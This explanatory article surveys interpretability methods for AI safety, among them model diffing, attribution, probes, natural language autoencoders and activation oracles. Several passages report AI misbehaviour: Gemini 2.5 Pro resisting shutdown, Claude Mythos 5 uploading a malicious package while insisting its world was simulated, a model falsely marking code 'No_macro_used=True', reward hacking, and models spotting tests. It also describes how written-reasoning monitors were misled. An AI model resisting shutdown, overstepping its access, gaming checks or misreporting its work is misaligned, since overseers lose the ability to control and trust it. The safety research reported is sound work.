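Cammarata's argument for studying everything goes beyond the readability of single neurons. He claims that networks use one learning principle almost everywhere, so researchers can start ordinary scientific work on them now. With modern models and tools, he says, this work goes better than most people expect. It should also get easier, because each neuron researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. Bigger models help too, since their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise. His last step, which he labels "highly speculative", is that studying the network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs.

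If understanding does compound like this, mapping a whole network could be easier than finding only the parts that matter for safety. Cammarata writes that the word "deception", for example, is a useful place to start, but that the parts that contribute to deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that researchers won't know about until they look. This fits well with Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for internal conflicts, which mattered in a case of false output although its label didn't mention deception. Perhaps the best argument for putting the catalogue first is that someone who starts with a list of worrying words has already decided what the answer will look like.

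He expects AI agents to do most of the work. In a post reproduced in Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215*, he predicts that researchers will have reached the ambitious goal "by the time we need it most", and perhaps before long. For a small model, even people could do the reading. At one minute each, one person could go through all the neurons in GPT-2 XL in about 5,100 hours, or two and a half working years. The features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would take 283 working years.

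The reader would still be left with many neurons that lack a clear explanation. If 70% of GPT-2 XL's neurons have one main meaning, about 92,000 do not. Cammarata doesn't yet understand between 20,000 and 40,000 of every million poles in Qwen3-32B. That would be an excellent result for most scientific purposes. But the remainder matters a great deal for a claim that no dangerous mechanism exists anywhere in a model, and there is no reason to assume that it resembles the rest. A hidden goal might well involve unusual neurons that are hard to interpret.

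Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, *Media Monitor* reports. That figure and the 90% probably measure different things, so they may not conflict. Knowing what a neuron responds to is a first step towards knowing what the network computes with it, and even knowing what every neuron responds to would not test the assumption about dangerous combinations. Nanda worries that a harmless-looking neuron could be part of a dangerous plan when another is active with it. Chris Potts of Stanford University is harsher, and says the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier.

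Cammarata has promised a companion paper with more detail on the language-model audits. It had not appeared when IBTimes UK covered the dispute, and after the revision of 30 October, Head Topics still described the findings as unverified and not peer-reviewed. To settle the argument over definitions, the paper would have to state in advance what counts as one meaning, report how often independent judges agree, and test whether the labels predict a neuron's activity on new text. That test would also allow a fair comparison with the 1.7% from 2023.

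## The view that research should start from a safety question

A developer whose model has just attacked a real company needs an explanation within weeks and can't wait for a complete catalogue of the model's neurons or features. Many researchers now think they should start with a safety question, such as why the attack happened, and examine only the mechanisms relevant to it, even if they never learn what most of the model does.

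Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made the best-known case for this view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring whether they had succeeded.

Anthropic, where the idea of enumerative safety began, described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team used to focus on breaking models down into parts and fully understanding them. It now puts much more effort into work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continues to do basic science.

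Lindsey's first reasons are more about the models than about any failure of the catalogue. Developers mostly monitor a model by reading its answers and written reasoning, which works less well if the model does more of its thinking unwritten. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and people want to know why.

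### Narrow claims need less evidence

In a companion post, the team at Google DeepMind explains what it wants from interpretability with an example in which a model puts a security hole into the software that is supposed to monitor it. The model may be scheming, which would call for an alarm and a thorough fix, or it may just be confused, which would call for something much milder. The team describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", which requires evidence about one act rather than about the whole model.

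DeepMind's researchers had already tried this on an easier case. Gemini 2.5 Pro had sometimes interfered with its own shutdown to finish a task, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers settled the question by reading the model's reasoning and varying its instructions, without examining any features. When they made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, the model stopped resisting.

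Nanda came to this approach partly through disappointment with sparse autoencoders. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the posts appeared, he says he learned little from the first half of 2024, when his team was trying to improve scores for how well the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activations. The team then tried using them for particular tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had expected, but simpler methods beat them when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

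Nanda's team at Google DeepMind now starts from a distant goal, such as making future models believe that they are not being tested, and looks for a task on today's models that can stand in for it. In its post, the team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail. Researchers may also explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to stop exploring after two weeks and look for a task that would confirm what they found.

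The value of this approach depends heavily on the stand-in task. For example, if researchers measured success by how rarely a model mentions being tested, they might improve their score without making progress towards the goal, by finding a method that stops the model from mentioning the test but leaves it just as aware of it.

### Comparing a model before and after training

When researchers do need to look inside a model, they have to choose a few features from millions. One way is model diffing, which means comparing the internals of two versions of a model to find what training changed. In its simplest form, researchers run the same prompts through both versions, use one dictionary to measure the features in each, and compute for every feature i

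Δᵢ = (mean activation of feature i in the new version) − (mean activation of feature i in the old version)

They then rank the features by Δᵢ and examine the top of the list.

The ranking depends on how researchers measure the change. Suppose a feature for legal language rises from 3.0 to 3.6 and a feature for cruelty rises from 0.02 to 0.50. The legal feature ranks higher by absolute increase, 0.6 against 0.48, even though the cruelty feature is now 25 times as active as before. Averages also hide rare events. If a feature goes from zero to 20 on one token in 100,000, its mean rises by only 0.0002, and a hidden goal could well produce a change like that.

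The best-known application concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example starts behaving badly in general. Researchers had found that, after training on code with deliberate security holes, GPT-4o sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI searched a dictionary of about 2.1 million features for the cause. They ranked the features by how much their activity had increased after training and kept the top 1,000.

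They then used steering to test the shortlist. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it would start giving malicious answers, and subtracted it from the misaligned models' activations to see whether they would stop. The strongest feature, which they called the toxic persona, is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others were related to sarcasm. The researchers concluded that training on bad examples had strengthened a character that the model had already learned from its training text. They also found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to undo the misalignment in one model.

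This result favors the question-first approach. The shortlist contained about one feature in 2,100, so a person spending a minute on each label could read them all in roughly 17 hours. But the researchers had caused the misalignment themselves and knew which two versions of the model to compare.

Model diffing can also use neurons instead of a dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model (one trained further on a narrower set of examples) with the same neuron in the original. They find that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had, which fits OpenAI's account of the toxic persona. Using neurons also avoids a weakness of dictionaries, since a dictionary trained on the original model may lack a direction that matters only in the fine-tuned one.

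### Tracing a response to particular features

A feature can become more active after training without contributing to the behaviour that worries people. Attribution looks for features that did contribute. Researchers choose a number that describes the output, such as the log probability of a false sentence, and compute its gradient g with respect to the activation. The gradient gives the rate at which the number changes when they alter the activation slightly. The score for feature i is

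attributionᵢ = fᵢ × (g · dᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ is its decoder direction. The slope in brackets estimates how much the output would change per unit of the feature, and multiplying it by fᵢ estimates the feature's total contribution. Suppose one feature has an activation of 4 and a slope of 0.1, and another has an activation of 0.5 and a slope of 2. The second feature is much less active but scores 1.0, while the first scores 0.4. Cases like this could help explain why Templeton and colleagues found such a weak correlation between activity and effect.

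Attribution takes little compute because researchers can score every active feature with one forward and one backward pass through the model. Removing each feature in turn would take a separate run for each, or up to 300 runs for a typical token in Claude 3 Sonnet. But the scores are only estimates, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and removing a strong feature is a large change. Two features may also do the same job, so removing either one alone barely changes the output.

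In a follow-up at OpenAI, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), Dupré la Tour and Dan Mossing compared good and bad responses from the same model, rather than comparing two models, and looked for the features whose attribution differed most. They applied this method to a model with emergent misalignment and to another that validated users' beliefs too readily. The top feature for both was provocative, outraged language, which few people would have thought to search for in the overly validating model.

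Researchers still have to steer with the shortlisted features, since attribution can be wrong. In a careful test, they generate many responses at several steering strengths, have them graded by a judge that isn't told which feature was changed, and repeat the procedure with random directions for comparison. Some features have little effect no matter how active they are. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's effectiveness for steering is related to its connections with later parts of the network, which might help researchers choose better candidates. Steering also has side effects that can make its results hard to interpret.

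### Chance findings among millions of features

If researchers compare enough features, some will differ between two sets of responses by chance. The usual check for this is the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. Many studies accept results with a p-value below 5%. At that threshold, if researchers tested 34 million features and none really differed, about 1.7 million would pass.

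The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests:

0.05 / 34,000,000 ≈ 0.0000000015

Each feature then needs a p-value below about 1.5 in a billion. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less, but it makes real differences harder to find. For a typical test, researchers would need about six times as many examples as they would to detect the same difference in a single feature. If they had already narrowed the search to 200 features, the threshold would be 0.00025, and they would need only about 2.6 times as many examples as for a single feature. Asking a narrow question first has this advantage only if they choose the 200 features using separate data or for reasons unrelated to the result.

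An independent researcher's comparison of concealment and confession is a small example. The model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its makers had trained to exploit biases in the system that graded its answers and to conceal this goal. For each of 3,573 prompts, the dataset contained one response that concealed the goal and one that confessed it. The researcher averaged the model's activations over each response, converted the averages into 65,536 features, and tested which features differed. The corrected significance threshold was about 7.6 in ten million, and by the researcher's count 43 features passed.

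That count may be slightly too high. One of the five example features has a p-value of about 4.5 in a million, nearly six times the threshold. Only two of the five would pass the threshold for a dictionary of 34 million features.

Even a tiny p-value does not show that a feature is related to concealment. One of the 43 features was active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on responses that began by praising the question. The researcher ran the same responses through the original Llama model, which has no planted goal. The praise feature still showed about half the difference, so much of that difference must come from wording that anyone can read. Another feature differed only in the trained model, which makes it a better candidate for a link to concealment. The researcher did not steer with any of the features or claim that they cause concealment.

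### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, did suspiciously well on tests of whether it would misbehave. Nanda puts its rate of misaligned behaviour at 0%. But it was also much better than its predecessors at recognising tests. According to Anthropic's system card, the safety report published with the model, it said it suspected a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. Its internal representation of being tested, known as evaluation awareness, may have been present more often.

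The interpretability team, led by Lindsey, first asked what had changed during training. They compared earlier and later versions of the model on test scenarios and found that features related to fake or suspicious content, among others, had become more active. They also used a simpler method to build directions for evaluation awareness, taking the difference between activations on prompts that suggested a test and prompts that suggested a real user. When they subtracted these directions from the model's activations during the tests, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

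DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses this as its motivating example. Nanda particularly likes that the successful method was so crude, and says the ambition to understand nearly everything contributed nothing to it. That seems a little unfair, because the feature dictionary helped show what training had changed. But nobody had to understand most of the model, or even most of the dictionary, to get a useful result.

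The steered model's behaviour is harder to interpret. It is meant to show what the model would do if it believed the situation was real, but steering could also have disturbed the model in other ways. Awareness of a test doesn't always make models behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about what a test requires of them respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's idea of what the test is for helps explain the gap. A developer therefore can't assume that suppressing evaluation awareness will reveal worse behaviour, or that unchanged behaviour means the steering has failed.

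### What Claude believed when it attacked real systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept writing that everything around it was simulated.

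In its first report, Anthropic largely accepted what the models wrote. In a later, much longer assessment, which adds a fourth incident, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It now thinks Mythos 5 misread the evidence in ways that justified continuing its task.

The most informative experiments were probably those that changed the evidence available to the model. The investigators went back to points in the transcript, edited what the model could see, and let it continue. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The investigators also showed individual outputs from the incident to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier conversation. These copies were much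 more likely to recognise the outputs as signs of a real system.

The interpretability evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic says its analyses of activations "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state indicated. Its analyses of an internal research model involved in another incident weakly suggested that the model had rationalised the evidence to continue. Anthropic did not find a single root cause in training.

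On the pragmatic view this is a normal outcome, though it would disappoint someone who expected interpretability to read off the model's true beliefs. Activations are one more source of evidence about a narrow question, and they can be wrong in different ways from the other sources. Such a source is useful because monitors that read a model's written reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they, like the model, accepted its argument that the world was simulated.

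Experiments that rerun a transcript need a starting point, and the runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. DeepMind's companion post describes a way to find the important moments. Researchers let the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence in its reasoning and 100 times from just after it, then compare how often it reaches a given answer. With samples of that size, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points, so the method detects sentences with large effects much more reliably than sentences with small ones.

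### Probes for a known concept

When researchers already know which concept they want to find, they can do without a dictionary. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and estimates whether a particular thing is present. Researchers can build a simple one by collecting activations x on examples of cheating and of honest work, and computing

w = (mean of x on cheating examples) − (mean of x on honest examples)

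The score for a new activation is w · x, and the probe raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. This method doesn't require reading feature labels or correcting for millions of features.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) uses this method to find a direction for reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task. Leon Bergen, Usha Bhalla and colleagues derived the direction from simple synthetic examples of code, then looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another described an AI system that cheated by hiding information in an image. Neither is a coding exercise, which suggests that the direction represents something broader than the examples.

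The team studied three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests of AI agents, and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of the runs. They report that their probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model misses when reading the written reasoning. The rates are so high partly because the definition of reward hacking is broad, covering reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions as well as more obvious cheating. Goodfire also sells interpretability tools, so independent replication would be valuable.

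A monitor's alarms are more likely to be correct when hacking is common. Suppose a probe catches 90% of hacks and falsely flags 5% of honest runs. About 95% of its alarms are correct if half of all runs involve hacking, but fewer than 2% are correct if only one run in a thousand does. These numbers are invented, but any probe's alarms would become less reliable if it moved from a test full of cheating to ordinary use, where cheating is rarer. DeepMind's companion post suggests using probes as a first layer that takes little compute, then investigating flagged cases with slower, more resource-intensive methods.

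Shone and Dunlap's results also suggest that simple tools trained on labelled examples do well on known concepts. They chose neurons to detect harmful text without using any labelled examples. These detectors generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Someone with a precise question and good examples may therefore gain little from a dictionary of features, however accurate its labels are.

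### Having to know what to ask

One objection is that nobody can build a probe for a danger they haven't thought of. For example, Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in its incidents, because none included an exercise with mixed signs of realism and no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic has since added such a test, but it expects that other gaps remain. The problem is worse for hidden goals, since a model with one may cause no incident for its developers to investigate.

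Some critics worry more broadly that researchers who have to justify each project by its effect on safety may miss discoveries like Newton's and Darwin's, whose uses neither man could have predicted. Supporters of the pragmatic approach reply that most progress comes from solving particular problems. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both Nanda and Leo Gao, says that each side has understood something important and missed something too.

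The better reply to the first objection is that a question can be much vaguer than its answer. OpenAI's researchers asked what had changed in a misaligned model and found a toxic persona without having to name it beforehand. Nanda recommends sparse autoencoders as a source of such unexpected hypotheses. His team has also had language models read records of Gemini 3 Pro's training and report anything strange, and the models found evaluation awareness and unusual displays of emotion. Newer tools, such as the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), write a description of an activation without researchers having to specify what to look for.

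Even a vague question has to start from something, such as an odd response or a difference between two versions of a model. If both versions have the same hidden goal, comparing them won't reveal it. The developer could instead compare the current model with a version from before it learned to act as an assistant, when the goal may not yet have existed. But the list of changes would then include everything the model had learned about following instructions, refusing requests and being polite, and the developer would have to find the hidden goal among them.

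## The view that AI systems should read the internals and report

A list of everything training changed in a model could be very long, and its entries are only labels. Some researchers would rather have an AI system read the model's activations and describe them in sentences, or run the whole investigation and report its findings.

A dictionary can only describe an activation as a mixture of the features it contains. Suppose the features labelled "Russian" and "the user" are both active. The user may be writing in Russian or asking about Russia, or the model may have mistaken an English speaker for a Russian. The two labels can't distinguish these cases the way a sentence could. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that dictionaries have hard-to-predict gaps, and that someone still has to work out what each feature means. Their method, published at Anthropic in May 2026, replaces the dictionary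 with ordinary English.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a text explanation, and the reconstructor turns that explanation back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the explanation must have carried much of the original's information.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target, the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to explain a vector and contains a placeholder token. Researchers replace the numbers that normally represent that token with the activation, and the verbalizer writes four or five short snippets about it. The reconstructor stops at layer l, the layer the activation came from. It reads the explanation inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map converts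 its last activation into an estimate of the original one.

Training makes the average squared error of these guesses small:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the target's activation, scaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's explanation of it, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's guess. E stands for the average over many activations and explanations. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

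FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

The vector h̄ is the mean activation, so an FVE of 0 means the NLA does no better than always guessing the mean, and an FVE of 1 is perfect. If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the NLA reduces it to 0.15, the FVE is 0.7 and 30% of the variance is unexplained.

Plain copies of the target do badly at first. The verbalizer writes nonsense because, as a language model, it was never given an activation in place of a word. To give both models a warm start, the researchers cut off ordinary texts at random points, record the target's activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the truncated text. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

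The rest of the training uses reinforcement learning, which needs no summaries. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations z of each activation h, and each explanation receives the reward −‖h − AR(z)‖². Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations like those that scored best. The reconstructor is trained on the same explanations to predict the true activations. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from how it wrote after the warm start. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ended with an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

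### What the loss leaves out

The loss compares two vectors and does not measure whether the explanation is true or even readable. Gibberish would earn the full reward if the reconstructor could recover the right activation from it. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. The warm start and the drift penalty keep the explanations in English, but neither checks whether they are true.

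A false statement can also earn a reward. If a text is about Korea's Joseon dynasty, for example, naming a king whom the text never mentions might still help the reconstructor produce an activation close to the original. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) put it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, good reconstruction shows that an explanation identifies an activation, but not that it describes the activation accurately.

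Training can also fail to reward the verbalizer for including true information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" is true and rules out half the possibilities. But right and left average out to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess has an expected squared error of 2 with or without the explanation.

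In the warm start, the verbalizer learns from Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. An explanation that sounds like a plausible train of thought is also weak evidence on its own, because the verbalizer learned to sound like that before it was rewarded for rebuilding activations.

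### From Russian replies to faulty training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on one of these conversations, and the idea that the user's first language was really Russian recurred in the explanations. It appeared even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

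They then looked at five conversations, in each of which the model had switched to a different language, and counted how often the explanations named that language and how often they named others. The explanations named the right language well before the model wrote a word of it, and almost never named other foreign languages. This was an important control, since a verbalizer that named languages at random would have mentioned the others too.

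The researchers guessed that the model had learned this fixation from training data in which somebody had translated foreign prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for faint signs of the user's "real" language and answer in it. They later found training data of exactly this kind.

This is probably the best example of how an explanation can lead to a conclusion, because the conclusion doesn't depend on the explanation being true. Anyone can read the faulty examples. If the NLA had been wrong, the search would most likely have found nothing and wasted some time. Retraining the model without those examples would test more directly whether they caused the switching. It would also help to know how many other ideas from NLA explanations produced no findings.

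Another case shows why the researchers read explanations in context. They gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a rigged tool that returned 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand, and an attribution graph (a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output) supported this. Some explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. An auditor who only searched the explanations for "deception" could easily have concluded that the model had planned to deceive.

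### Suspicions the model doesn't write down

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is about to have it replaced and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined, and nothing it wrote suggested that it suspected a test. However, the NLA explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

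To measure evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, had the NLA explain the activations there, and had another model grade whether each explanation showed awareness. If any of the 50 did, they counted the whole transcript as aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time.

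By this measure, the rate of awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never expressed suspicion in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a common programming benchmark. The rate in real conversations on claude.ai was under 1%.

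Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed when it should. They compared tests with real use. They also steered the model's representations of being tested, and on all six evaluations the measure rose when they steered towards those representations and fell when they steered away. They then had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For instance, a chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

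These checks make it likely that the measure tracks something related to testing. The percentages are much less reliable, and the researchers recommend using them only for comparisons. A transcript counts as aware if any of 50 explanations is flagged, which magnifies the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand (an invented rate), about 5% of transcripts would count as aware even if none were. The researchers estimated the noise from 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, two of which were flagged. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a score of 6% on an evaluation is hard to distinguish from noise, while 26% is clearly higher. Some of the flagged explanations on SWE-bench also showed little more than recognition of the benchmark's format, which a model could have without believing it was being tested.

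The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test. The 50 tokens were a small sample of responses thousands of tokens long, which explains part of the gap. But the explanations did not mention the suspicion even at tokens right next to where the model wrote it, so they could also miss suspicion that the model does not write down.

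Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two problems with simply asking the model whether it thought it was being tested. To answer, the model may reread the whole conversation and draw conclusions it had not drawn at the time, and a deceptive model might lie.

### False details with the right theme

NLA explanations contain many false statements, which the researchers call confabulations. To count them, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims that could be checked against the input text. Claims about general themes were right about 64% of the time, while specific quotations or numbers were right only 24% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation named a chronicle that was not in the passage.

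Anthropic's researchers therefore read explanations for their themes and give more weight to claims that appear at several nearby tokens, because repeated claims were more often true. Deleting true claims from an explanation also hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. This difference held on average but was too noisy to show whether any one claim was true.

Lek and colleagues, who checked NLAs independently, gave a harsher assessment. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. This count may overstate the errors a little, because a correct claim about what the model was about to write would also count as unsupported. The explanations were still clearly informative, since a judge who saw only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99%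 of the time. Knowing the theme helps a lot on such a test, so the team also used pairs of texts that differ in one relevant detail, such as who lent a book to whom. The explanations also carried some information about these details, and they carried more as training went on.

It is less clear whether training makes the confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the confabulation rate stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues reran the method on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstruction improved. Different target models or judges could account for the disagreement. Lek and colleagues also tried a remedy, Flow-NLA, which gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and has it remove the noise. An explanation that rules out wrong candidates helps with the denoising even if it doesn't shift the average.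 Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information with less growth in confabulation.

Getting the theme right is enough for some purposes, such as noticing that a model keeps thinking about Russian, but many safety questions depend on the details. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros for a task, used one anyway, and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its code. The NLA explanations included phrases such as "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". They are probably right about the theme, that someone might check the code. It is less clear whether the model meant to deceive the checker or only represented that such a line could deceive one, because NLAs often get that kind of detail wrong. The Decoder reported a deliberate attempt to deceive. That may well be true, since the line is false, but the explanations alone don't establish it.

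### Readers that answer questions

An NLA describes a model's activations without being given a question about them. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the usual training, in which the oracle learns from conversations where an instruction fixes the right answer in advance, from a set of yes-or-no tasks, and from predicting the words before or after the activations it receives.

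Asking an oracle questions is convenient, but a question can give away the answer. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can guess from the wording, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian unprompted had no such hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10% either way. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, confidently made up a story about memorable brand names.

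A subtler problem is text inversion. If an oracle says that the target represents the user as angry, it may have found anger in the activation. But it may also have used the activation to reconstruct the user's words, "this is the third time I've asked", and inferred the anger itself, in which case its answer isn't evidence of what the target had concluded. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a setting that helps separate these possibilities. It takes several copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it, and reads them with a verbalizer trained only on the original model. All the copies receive the same user message, so a verbalizer that only reconstructed that message would write the same thing about each copy and could not tell the secret words apart.

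An oracle also has to do better than asking the target model directly. In an informal experiment in *Activation Oracles* (2025), a model described the film *Her* and got three of fourteen details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, two of which were wrong. Asking the model follow-up questions about its own answer worked about equally well. One example proves very little in either direction, and the researchers did not pursue it, but direct questioning is the right baseline for judging an oracle.

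### Agents that run the investigation

NLAs and oracles produce descriptions of activations that someone else has to test. InterpAgent, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, tests its own descriptions. When a user asks for features related to a topic, one agent compares activations across groups of prompts to find features that distinguish the groups. Another agent tests several competing descriptions of a feature and revises the ones that fail. It tests each description on 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't.

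The standard label for one feature was about "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting, but the agent's tests showed that the feature actually activated on informal French, which the label had missed. For another feature, descriptions as different as computer code and medical research fit about equally well, and the agent reported that the feature had no single meaning. Both results are more useful to an auditor than a confident one-line label.

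The overall figures are less impressive than they look. A revised description scored highest for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each comparison included five descriptions, the original label and one from each of four rounds of revision. If all five had been equally good and the highest score had been random, a revised description would have scored highest 80% of the time. The revised descriptions often resemble one another, so 80% may be too strict a standard. Still, a better test would compare the original label with the final revision alone, on new prompts.

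InterpAgent also carried out a small safety audit. When asked for a feature related to explosives, it found a direction and steered the model against it. The model then stopped refusing one sensitive request, but it still refused an unrelated illegal request and answered a harmless one normally. This is evidence that the direction contributes to some refusals, though it comes from very few prompts. The agent that looks for features also needs groups of prompts to compare, so somebody still has to decide what to look for.

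The most ambitious plan is *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, by Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford. It proposed a system in January 2026 for people who know their own field but not neural networks. For example, a doctor could ask why a model advised against surgery. An investigator model, trained much like an activation oracle, would read that model's activations. An agent would choose further tools, test explanations and permanently correct the model if the doctor found a mistake.

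Barez wants the agent to design experiments that separate rival explanations. For example, a component that seems to detect old age might instead detect medical risk. The agent would give the model one case of a young patient with many risk factors and another of an old patient with few, and see which activates the component. If the component detects risk, removing it to fix an age bias would make the model's medical advice worse.

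Barez thinks a good explanation helps an expert catch a mistake, and a good account of a mechanism leads to a working repair. These standards are harder to meet than sounding right. But part of the plan is circular. To remove the influence of a patient's hair colour, for example, the system would change the target until the investigator no longer detected that influence, then use the investigator to check whether the change had worked. The change might only have hidden the influence from the investigator. Changing the hair colour in the patient's record and seeing whether the advice changes would be a safer test. The plan is a proposal, and the complete system does not exist yet.

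### Who checks the reader

The obvious objection to this view is that the AI system reading the internals is also a language model, whose own internals are as hard to understand as the target's. A second AI system that checked the first would need checking too.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how well a monitor could tell a true explanation of an activation from a false one. The monitor was the NLA's own reconstructor, which should have an advantage over any person because it trained with the verbalizer and can compare its reconstruction with the real activation. It ranked the correct explanation above explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 pairs, a result that far from 50% would happen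 by chance about one time in eight.

The experiment is small and covers a single NLA. It also treats the verbalizer's explanation as true, though verbalizers confabulate so often that some of the original claims may have been false. But the result fits the other evidence that NLAs are much better at themes than at details. These were also the easy cases, because anyone can check a claim about a conversation by reading the conversation, which isn't possible for a claim about what the model intends.

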